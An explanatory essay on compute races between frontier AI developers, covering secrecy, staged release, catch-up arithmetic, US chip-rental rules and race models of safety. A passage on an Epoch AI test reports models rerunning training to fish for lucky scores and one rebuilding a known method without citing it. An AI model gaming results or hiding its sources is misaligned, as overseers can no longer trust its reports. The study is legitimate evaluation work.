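# Compute races between AI developers and the case for secrecy and staged release

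## The worry, and what a developer can withhold

In a compute race, AI developers compete to build the most capable AI systems, and much of the result depends on computing power, or "compute". Compute means the chips a developer owns or rents and the hours it can run them. The competitors are frontier developers, the companies and laboratories that train models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

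People who work on AI safety worry about such races because a developer that stops to test a model and fix the problems it finds moves more slowly than a rival that does neither. If the less careful rival also has more chips, the careful developer may fall behind and gain nothing from its caution. One proposed remedy is secrecy, in which the careful developer withholds its methods or models so that rivals learn less from them. In staged release, a milder remedy, the developer first opens a model to a few users, or in a limited form, and observes the results before going further. Opponents of secrecy fear what a handful of companies could do with powerful systems that nobody else can use or inspect. Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how far compute determines who leads, how long a lead lasts and how much precautions slow a developer down.

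### How a developer makes a model and sells it

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing it line by line. They start with a mathematical function that contains a vast number of adjustable values, feed it examples, measure how far its output is from the right one, and shift each value slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this step many times, using as many chips as they can get. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), calls the product "grown more than designed" and adds that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

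A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they are what the developer has paid for. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model or train it further, for instance so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

Running a model also takes compute, and using more can improve its answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, improved steadily with more training and with more time to think about each question. A developer with many chips therefore benefits both when it trains the model and when it uses it.

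Most leading developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. A customer's question goes to the company's data center, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. The company can refuse a request, watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model. It loses these powers over a model once it publishes the weights, which makes the model "open-weight".

A developer that lacks the compute to serve more users can still spread its model by publishing the weights. In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*). It still planned to publish the weights within days. Other organizations could then run the model on their own machines, so Moonshot's shortage of chips would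 do less to limit the model's spread.

### The argument in four steps

The worry about careful developers has a definite structure:

1. More compute tends to give more capable models.
2. Precautions cost time and compute.
3. Whoever first reaches some decisive level of capability shapes what happens afterwards.
4. So a less careful developer with more compute may overtake a careful one, and the care will have been wasted.

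Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) is an early popular version of this worry. It imagines a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral "will win any fair fight" because skipping the tests is quicker. The hope had been that Dr. Good would have an unfair advantage, with all the best researchers on his side. Publication removes that advantage because Dr. Amoral can download whatever Dr. Good has discovered and switch it on.

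Sixteen days later, Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, explicitly raised the role of compute in an email that *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces. He wrote that if OpenAI published everything, "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" could easily build an unsafe AI. His warning applies if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one and if capability at some point jumps very fast. Both conditions are still disputed.

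To assess the first step, we need to know how much capability an extra unit of compute adds, and how far better methods can make up for having fewer chips. Pachocki holds that compute drives progress over any period of several years, and that even advances in method tend to go to those with access to compute. If he is right, better methods are a poor substitute for more chips. People at OpenAI had a different view in February 2016, when Sutskever told colleagues that the field lacked key ideas, that top people produce those ideas, and that massive clusters of machines "play a less important role".

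Developers clearly give something up when they take precautions, but it is hard to tell how much from the length of a delay. OpenAI spent about six months after the main training of GPT-4 making it safer and easier to use, according to Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*. Half a year is a long delay in a race, but a developer with no interest in safety would have wanted some of that work for its customers' sake. The second step requires an estimate of the time, compute or usefulness that a developer gives up for safety and does not get back in sales. It also requires evidence that developers do skimp on safety when a rival draws near.

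The argument probably depends most on its third step. The Slate Star Codex version assumes a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly animal-level intelligence to far beyond the human level in about a month. If capability rises slowly instead, many developers end up with systems of similar strength, and finishing a few months behind matters little. The essay concedes that openness makes most sense in that case. The current form of the idea is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. Pachocki expects the present pace of progress to be sustainable into that phase. The third step would gain support if the leader then pulled further ahead because its AI did better research, and lose support if rivals caught up as quickly as before.

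Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only when precautions delay a developer by more than its lead. A developer that is six months ahead and spends four months on precautions is still first. Even if a careful developer loses the race, its precautions are not entirely wasted if the rival copies its safety techniques, or if customers and governments come to expect them of everyone.

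Developers may also disagree about which of them is Dr. Amoral. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman suggested to Elon Musk that "someone other than Google" should build advanced AI first. Musk wrote the following February that a victory for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would be "really bad news". Both emails are in the same archive. DeepMind's researchers presumably did not consider themselves careless. Any developer can claim to be the careful one, and if several do, each can describe its reason for speeding up as concern for safety.

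### Four things to withhold, and three reasons

If the argument has force, a careful developer will want to avoid helping its rivals. "Openness" is too blunt a word for that decision. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, separated technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as goals and timelines, and proposed a separate judgment for each kind. For a developer today there are four things to decide about:

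- Methods: the research findings, code, data and training recipes behind a model. They help a rival build its own next model, provided it has the compute.
- Weights. They give a rival the finished model, with no need to repeat the training.
- Knowledge of what a model can do, including test results and the fact that the model exists at all. A rival learns from it what is possible and how far behind it is. Outsiders also need it to prepare for the dangers.
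- Access to the model. Customers get its abilities while the developer keeps control, though a rival can collect the answers and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation.

A developer can release one of these and keep the others. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none included the full data recipe. With GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI sold access to the model and published test scores, but withheld the weights, the model's size, the contents of the training data and the number of chips. A developer can also release only part of a category. Krakovna thought papers less risky than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a description, and suggested that a developer might publish the code that defines an AI's objective but withhold the code that pursues it.

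Developers have three main reasons for withholding their work. The first is to prevent misuse. GPT-4, for example, could help a person find ways to make improvised chemical weapons. The second is to slow down rivals who would take fewer precautions. The third is commercial advantage, which gives a company reason to slow down every rival, including the careful ones, and outsiders can't distinguish this motive from the second.

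GPT-4 shows how easily people can confuse commercial secrecy with a safety measure. Sutskever told Kahn that OpenAI withheld the model's technical details mainly because "it is simply a competitive environment" and the company did not want competitors to reproduce its work quickly. He said safety would become an important reason later, once models could do serious harm. But OpenAI released GPT-4 with warnings about its dangers, so an observer could have thought it was already withholding the details for safety.

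OpenAI showed users a summary of o1's reasoning and hid the original, but it is unclear which of its reasons for doing so mattered most. In 2024 it listed user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring of the model among them, without ranking them. Monitoring is a real reason, because reading a model's reasoning for signs of bad intent works better if no one has trained the model to make that reasoning presentable. Two years later Pachocki wrote that monitoring had been the priority and preventing distillation secondary. His account may well be right, but nobody outside the company can check it.

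The distinction matters because a developer should act differently depending on why it withholds its work. A developer worried about misuse can share its methods with a trustworthy competitor. One that wants to slow careless rivals should still give them its safety techniques. A developer protecting its income has no such reason to share with either, so when it cites safety, it is asking for trust that the other two could earn by sharing.

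### From open research to wide access

In its founding announcement of December 11, 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit that would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Its co-chairs, Altman and Musk, defended this openness. Altman told an interviewer that most people are good and that many AIs in many hands would hold the occasional bad actor in check, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI far stronger than all others if it went wrong or the wrong person controlled it. Slate Star Codex quoted that interview to attack it, but the fear of concentrated power remains the best reason to distrust secrecy.

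The founders were already more guarded in private. According to the email archive, Altman planned in November 2015 to have the bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Sutskever went further in a January 2016 email, writing that it would "make sense to start being less open" as advanced AI came closer, and that sharing everything was the right course in the meantime "for recruitment purposes". That March, Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted a reply to a magazine's fact checker describing giving research away as the best approach only in the short term. An early OpenAI mission page, written when the organization had a staff of 60, said it would not keep information private "for private benefit" but expected to eventually keep some technologies private for safety reasons. The secrecy around GPT-4 breached that standard, if Sutskever's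 own account of the motive is right.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was the first academic treatment of this worry. Bostrom warned that sharing code and science could make the race so close that no leader could pause without losing the lead.

The need for money then changed OpenAI's position. In early 2017 it concluded that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), its name for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would take vast amounts of compute, and so billions of dollars a year. OpenAI (2024) recalled that this was far more than the founders thought a non-profit could raise. An organization that must attract investment on that scale has one more reason to guard its methods than a laboratory funded by donations.

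The change appeared in print in 2018. OpenAI published a Charter that spring, which it described as recent in testimony to Congress dated April 18 (OpenAI, 2018). In the Charter, OpenAI said it still published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce that in future, while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. It feared a race late in AGI's development that left no time for precautions, and promised to help a careful rival that came close to AGI first. It also said it had to be at the cutting edge of capability to have any influence, and that belief is a reason to race. Simon Willison compared versions of OpenAI's mission statement and found that in 2018 the company deleted a sentence about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities".

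OpenAI now promises access. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wants to put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible and to release it in steps, but he doesn't commit to publishing research.

At the end of 2026, the developers of the leading models all keep their weights private. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behind them. The order depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which used tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried both models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and neither met the standard for an employee.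 *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match earlier frontier scores. On December 3, it put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

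## How computing power becomes a lead, and how long a lead lasts

A three-month lag, like the one between the best open-weight model and the best closed one, can vanish within weeks or last for years. How long it lasts depends on how many chips each side has, how well it uses them, and how fast both are growing. Simple arithmetic shows how a developer can be ahead today but already on course to lose its lead.

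### Effective compute and the time to catch up

Chips and methods can partly stand in for each other. A developer that learns to train the same model with half the computation is in much the same position as one that has doubled its chips. Effective compute puts both on one scale:

effective compute = hardware × algorithmic efficiency

Hardware here means the amount of computation a developer can carry out, and algorithmic efficiency means how much capability its methods produce from a given amount of computation.

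Take a careful developer with 1 unit of hardware and an efficiency of 4, and a less careful rival with 3 units of hardware and an efficiency of 1. (The numbers are invented.) The careful developer has 4 units of effective compute against the rival's 3, so it is ahead with a third of the chips. Now suppose that its hardware grows 3-fold a year while the rival's grows 4-fold, and that neither side improves its methods. After t years, the rival's effective compute as a share of the careful developer's is

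(3 × 4^t) ÷ (4 × 3^t) = 0.75 × (4/3)^t

This reaches 1 when (4/3)^t equals 4/3, so the rival draws level after exactly one year.

| Years from now | Careful developer | Rival | Rival's relative position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 36 | 48 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 108 | 192 | 1.78 |

In general, if the careful developer starts with R times the rival's effective compute, and their effective compute grows by factors of C and V a year respectively, the rival catches up after ln R ÷ ln(V/C) years. If V is no larger than C, the rival never catches up. Small changes in the growth rates can greatly change the catch-up time. If the rival's hardware grew 3.5-fold a year instead of 4-fold, the rival would need about 22 months to catch up.

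The careful developer stays in front for a year, but its current lead is only about two and a half months. At 4-fold growth a year, the rival needs that long to go from 3 units of computing power to the 4 that the careful developer has now. If the careful developer paused for three months to test its model, the rival would overtake it before the tests ended.

The example also shows roughly how much secrecy could matter. The careful developer is ahead only because of its methods. A rival that learned enough of them to raise its efficiency from 1 to 1.34 would take the lead, and a rival that learned all of them would have three times the careful developer's effective compute. A developer whose advantage came from its chips would risk much less by publishing its methods.

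### When training gets cheaper for everyone

Training methods improve, and chips get cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a model to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computation a dollar buys had been doubling about every two years, and better algorithms had been halving the computation needed for that accuracy about every nine months. Together those rates imply a 160-fold fall in cost over four years, close to the actual 200-fold fall.

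Pilz and colleagues turn this into a small model. A developer spends i dollars. The price performance of hardware, f_h, converts the dollars into a number of operations, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts the operations into performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions rise over time, so any given level of performance takes less money to reach and more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Any given sum also buys more performance, which benefits the biggest spenders along with everyone else. They call this the performance effect.

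One analysis of how these effects combine uses three groups whose budgets stay constant: large investors who push the frontier, companies that spend heavily without trying to lead, and individuals or academics with little compute. The large investors reach a new capability first. Later the companies can train a model that has it, and eventually the academics can too, but by then the large investors have something better. So a capability can spread to everyone while the same few developers stay in front. In 2022 the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3, which had cost at least $4.6 million to train two years earlier, for a tenth of the price. On this analysis, we should expect such announcements even if the leader's position is perfectly secure.

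Assuming constant budgets probably makes the followers' position look better than it is. The computation used for the largest models has doubled about every six months since 2010, quadrupling each year, and Pilz and colleagues point out that the largest investors raised their spending much faster than others. The model also assumes that everybody can use every improvement in method, but large developers keep some to themselves.

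In a shorter version of the paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) discuss exceptions, including performance ceilings. Programs that recognize handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s and have had little room to improve since. Once a leader reaches a ceiling, its performance stops rising while the cost of matching it keeps falling, so the followers catch up.

In a winner-takes-all market, a developer may stay dominant even after others match its performance. Google built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, and people who already use these may not bother to switch to an equally good rival. Early profits can also pay for operations on a scale that latecomers cannot match.

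Zero-sum competition makes small leads valuable. If two trading firms chase the same price difference, the slightly faster one takes nearly all the profit. Similarly, a lawyer in a lawsuit only needs a better argument than the other side's.

The worry about careful developers depends on which of these situations advanced AI resembles. General research ability has no apparent ceiling, but a particular dangerous ability might have one, because once a model is good enough to help someone make a weapon, a better model adds little to the danger and people have to fear the weaker copies. Cyberattack and defense look closer to zero-sum. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders use the time before a dangerous capability spreads to build defenses, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt that this works everywhere, since even an excellent protein model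 may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

They also distinguish performance, such as the error rate on a test, from capabilities, such as solving coding problems. Performance improves smoothly with compute, but a capability may appear abruptly. A rival with 90 percent of the leader's effective compute may therefore lack an important capability entirely, or it may have no noticeable disadvantage.

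### Whether better ideas can beat more chips

The careful developer in the example leads on ideas alone. Whether it can keep that lead depends on where ideas come from. Pachocki describes new algorithms as "discoveries along the path of scaling" and wrote in September 2026 that meaningful algorithmic progress "tends to correlate with access to compute". Sutskever, by contrast, had early on put his faith in top people.

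A correlation between computing power and discoveries does not show that one causes the other. The companies with the most chips also have the most money for salaries, and researchers want to work where the chips are, so chips and discoveries would go together even if the chips contributed nothing to the discoveries. But chips could plausibly contribute. A laboratory that can try ten ideas while its rival tries one will usually find more that work. Some ideas can also be shown to work only in large training runs, which a small developer cannot afford.

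*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found evidence for that last point. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the best-known innovations of the period on small models, these accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. The largest share of the gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with the amount of compute. If the most valuable methods pay off most at large scale, a developer that hopes to win through better ideas is at a disadvantage, because those methods would help a rival with three times the hardware more if it got hold of them. Efficiency also varies with scale, so multiplying hardware by a fixed efficiency number, as in the one-year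 example, gives only a first approximation.

Methods also improve unevenly. The nine-month halving for image recognition is an average over separate inventions, which Pilz and colleagues note came in jumps. A developer could gain or lose a lead in methods suddenly, whereas building a data center takes time.

The usual counterexample is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a reasoning model called R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. R1 started from an existing DeepSeek model, V3, whose final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules. DeepSeek put the cost of that run at $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding earlier research and experiments. Many people concluded that chips mattered less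 than they had thought.

R1 shows that a lead can be short and that clever engineering can save a lot of compute. It is weaker evidence that a developer with few chips can reach a new capability first. OpenAI had already shown that training a model to reason at length was worthwhile, and the access effect predicts that later developers can reach a known level of capability with less compute. DeepSeek also published its methods, so developers with more chips could apply them on a larger scale. A stronger counterexample would be a company that took the lead with a small fraction of its rivals' compute and kept it, but at the end of 2026 the leading developers are still among those with the most chips.

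Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American systems in July 2026 with comparatively limited computing resources. But Moonshot faced allegations that it had improperly extracted capabilities from American models and used export-controlled Nvidia hardware (Yu, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, 2026). If the allegations are true, K3's strength came partly from other companies' compute and partly from chips that Moonshot was not supposed to have. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, is a clearer example of achieving strong performance with limited compute, if its own account is accurate. In November it released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a model). The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters (The Business Times, *US chip curbs,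 distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

In narrow fields, a good idea can make up for a larger shortage of computing power. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. For general-purpose models, ideas seem to make up for a shortage of chips mainly when a developer is behind, but the careful developer in the example needs ideas to make up for the shortage while it is ahead.

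### When AI systems do the research

If AI systems do most of the research, a developer's supply of ideas depends less on how many talented people it employs and more on how good its models are, how many copies it can run, and how many experiments those copies can try. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a future in which models design their own successors and the pace of progress depends on how much compute is available, or on how quickly the models find ways to use it more efficiently.

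Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its main codebase in May 2026. Before each release, the company also asks the new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. It measured a speedup of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster.

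A more open-ended project studied whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and recovered 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Claude agents recovered 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

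The Decoder describes a similar case at OpenAI, where GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, on its own from a fairly vague instruction. Post-training is the further training that shapes a model's behavior after the main run. Fortune (2026) reported that in August the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. But a person still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, and researchers gave agents very little of the high-level planning.

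These are companies' accounts of their own tools, and much of the work had a clear score to aim at. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could do the harder task of inventing a training method as good as one that people have invented (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). For comparison, Epoch chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to each develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours (3,000 hours of running time on a single chip) and no internet access. It had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

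Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. Its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People would have to check every result, which removes part of the saving.

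Epoch also tested two newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where its method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither fully solved the task, so training on a rival's idea is not yet enough for a model to reproduce the benefit.

I would not read too much into one task, and this one sets a high bar because Epoch compared the models with a method that had succeeded, while most ideas that human researchers try fail. Owen and Bye also think progress has been exceptionally fast. But a smaller study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, points the same way as theirs. In two cases, agents worked for six days on the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected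 both results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from the testing organization METR, add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure, so outsiders may be slow to notice when agents can do such research.

Automated research could help either side in the one-year example. If how fast methods improve depends on chips, the rival's efficiency might grow 3-fold a year and the careful developer's 2-fold. The rival's relative position after t years would then be 0.75 × 2^t, and it would draw level after five months instead of twelve. If it depends instead on the quality of the model doing the research, the careful developer's efficiency might grow 3-fold a year and the rival's 2-fold. The rival's relative position would then be 0.75 × (8/9)^t, so the careful developer's lead would grow even though the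 rival was still adding chips faster.

Experiments take a lot of computing power, which favors the developer with more chips. The company Prime Intellect carried out 153 autonomous research runs with 18 different models, and a single run could occupy eight Nvidia H200 chips for up to eight days, or about 1,500 chip-hours. At 3,000 chip-hours per project, as in Epoch's test, a developer with 100,000 chips free for research could complete 800 projects a day, while one with 10,000 could complete 80. To make up the difference, the developer with fewer chips would need a model that chose its experiments ten times as well.

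For now, reliance on people slows research on both sides. Anthropic found that once Claude wrote most of the code, human review became the bottleneck. While people choose the research directions and check the results, neither more chips nor a better model will translate fully into faster research.

### Who holds the chips, and how large the gaps are

Developers rarely publish a count of their chips, and the figures they do publish are hard to compare. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's compute had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. This is roughly 3-fold growth a year, the same rate as the careful developer in the example. Gigawatts measure the electricity that the data centers can draw, and newer chips do more with each watt. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's own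 AI chips, with more than a gigawatt due to come online in 2026. Google therefore supplies compute to one of its main competitors. Both statements are about a year old, so at 3-fold growth the current figures may be three times as high.

A developer also can't use all its chips for its next model, because it needs some to serve customers, as Moonshot's pause on new subscriptions showed. A successful model can therefore delay the next one, unless the developer uses the money from new customers to buy more chips.

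The gap in capability is easier to observe. The best open-weight model in early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is also Chinese, so its lag of 93 days is a reasonable figure for both open-weight and Chinese models. If frontier hardware grows 4-fold a year, the historical rate for the largest models, and methods improve about 2.5-fold a year, the historical rate for image recognition, then effective compute grows 10-fold a year. At that rate, a 93-day lag corresponds to a 1.8-fold advantage in effective compute for the leader. The leader's advantage over Amazon's Ergo, which lags by 177 days, is about 3-fold.

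The real difference in chips between Moonshot and the American leaders is probably much larger than 1.8-fold. If so, something other than chips must explain why their models score as closely as they do. Moonshot may have unusually efficient methods, it may have trained on answers from other companies' models, or the benchmarks may understate the gap. The comparison also covers only publicly available models. Developers work with a new model internally before they release it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, so the true lag is longer by those weeks or months.

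### The chip-access rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but until recently it did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in other countries. In early November 2026, Moonshot was reportedly seeking remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe through neoclouds, which are companies that specialize in renting out AI chips (Hess 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then moved to close the rental gap, saying it wanted to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions (BIS 2026).

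The rule took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a license to provide advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that gives "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or with a Chinese parent. The rule also covers Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, US export law's measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, a tiny cluster by frontier standards. An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among several data centers that it runs as one network.

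Data centers that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. BIS also added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because it feared that buyers there would pass the chips on. Qualifying American companies are exempt from these requirements.

Moonshot reacted within days by dropping a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute.

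Less frequent releases could substantially increase Moonshot's lag. Suppose each new model arrives three months behind the frontier. Just before its next release, the company would be up to nine months behind if it releases a model every six months, and up to fifteen if it releases one every twelve. This assumes that new models still arrive within three months of the frontier, which is optimistic for a company that has just lost a large part of its compute.

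Z.AI's case shows how hard it is to separate the effects of chips and copying. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. One of the newspaper's sources blamed the delay partly on American developers' better safeguards against distillation, and said that the new rule could push the release into 2027. If both explanations are right, Chinese developers had been relying on rented American chips and on the outputs of American models, and are now losing some of both. We will not be able to tell from slower releases in the coming year which loss mattered more.

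The rule also affects everyone else who wants chips. Asian data centers have been approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 percent between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour. The price may have fallen for other reasons, but if Chinese demand disappears, American developers can rent the chips their Chinese rivals have to give up. In the example, the rule would then lower the rival's growth rate and raise the leader's.

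BIS restricts companies based on where they are headquartered, regardless of how careful they are, so the rule would slow a cautious Chinese developer as much as a reckless one. An American developer can spend the extra months on safety tests or on a larger model.

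## How competition changes the caution developers take

A developer that gains a few extra months will be more tempted to use them to build a larger model if it thinks a rival is close behind. Economists and political scientists have studied this temptation with simple mathematical models of a race. The percentages below help show which assumptions make competition dangerous. They are not estimates of the chance of a real disaster, because nobody can measure most of the quantities in the race models.

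### A race with a single winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work extends or disputes. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

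A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e stands for enmity. The teams don't mind who wins if e is 0, while a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Total safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so µ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. At µ = 0.1, the weakest team can beat the strongest by taking slightly fewer precautions. At µ = 10, most gaps in capability between teams are too wide to close by skipping precautions.

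Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is ε × se/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

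se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build AI first, each choosing a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses s = µ/(ne), where n is the number of teams, e is how much each team minds a rival winning, and µ is how much capability matters, relative to skimping on safety, in deciding who wins. If µ/(ne) is more than 1, the teams choose total safety. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1 (a rival's win is as bad as a disaster), they choose s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent.

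Now suppose that each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams can afford more precautions than weak ones. Take two teams, and say that each spends a fixed share k of its capability on safety, so that s = kx and its score is (1 − k)x. A team with capability x wins with probability x/µ. If it lowers its safety by ε, it also beats rivals who are up to ε/(1 − k) more capable, which raises its chance of winning by ε/((1 − k)µ). Each extra win is worth kx × e, and the cost is ε times the x/µ chance that it would have won anyway. Setting gain equal to cost gives k = 1/(1 + e). For n teams the same reasoning gives

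s = x/(en − e + 1)

again with a maximum of 1. At e = 1, two teams each spend half their capability on safety. The stronger team wins, and at µ = 1 its capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third and the risk is 67 percent.

In the public case, all the teams know each other's capabilities. Call the gap between the best team and the second-best Δ. To draw level with a leader whose safety is s, the follower has to go down to s − Δ. If it then edged ahead and won, it could expect s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile as long as

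s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e

The leader therefore has to lower its safety to Δ/e, where Δ is the gap between the teams, because at that level the follower gains nothing by overtaking. If the gap is at least e, the leader can maintain total safety. With two teams and µ = 1, the gap averages one third, so at e = 1 the risk is again 67 percent.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these risks of disaster at e = 1:

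| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk falls as capability matters more (higher µ), and it is higher with five teams than with two, except when µ is high and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. Surprisingly, risk rises when teams know more about capability. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard and suggest that teams might do well to keep their own progress secret, though they add that such secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

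### Close races, wide gaps and bitter rivals

The formula for the public case is the clearest argument that close races are dangerous. At maximum enmity, the leader's safety equals its lead, so a lead of 0.1 means a 90 percent risk of disaster, a lead of 0.5 means a 50 percent risk, and a lead of 1 or more means no risk.

Lower enmity lets the leader take more care. If e is 0.5 and the gap is 0.3, the leader can choose a safety of 0.6, twice its lead. The follower could win only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, and it would do at least as well with half the value of the leader's safer AI as with the full value of its own. A developer that persuades its rivals that they would share in its success can therefore be more careful without increasing its lead.

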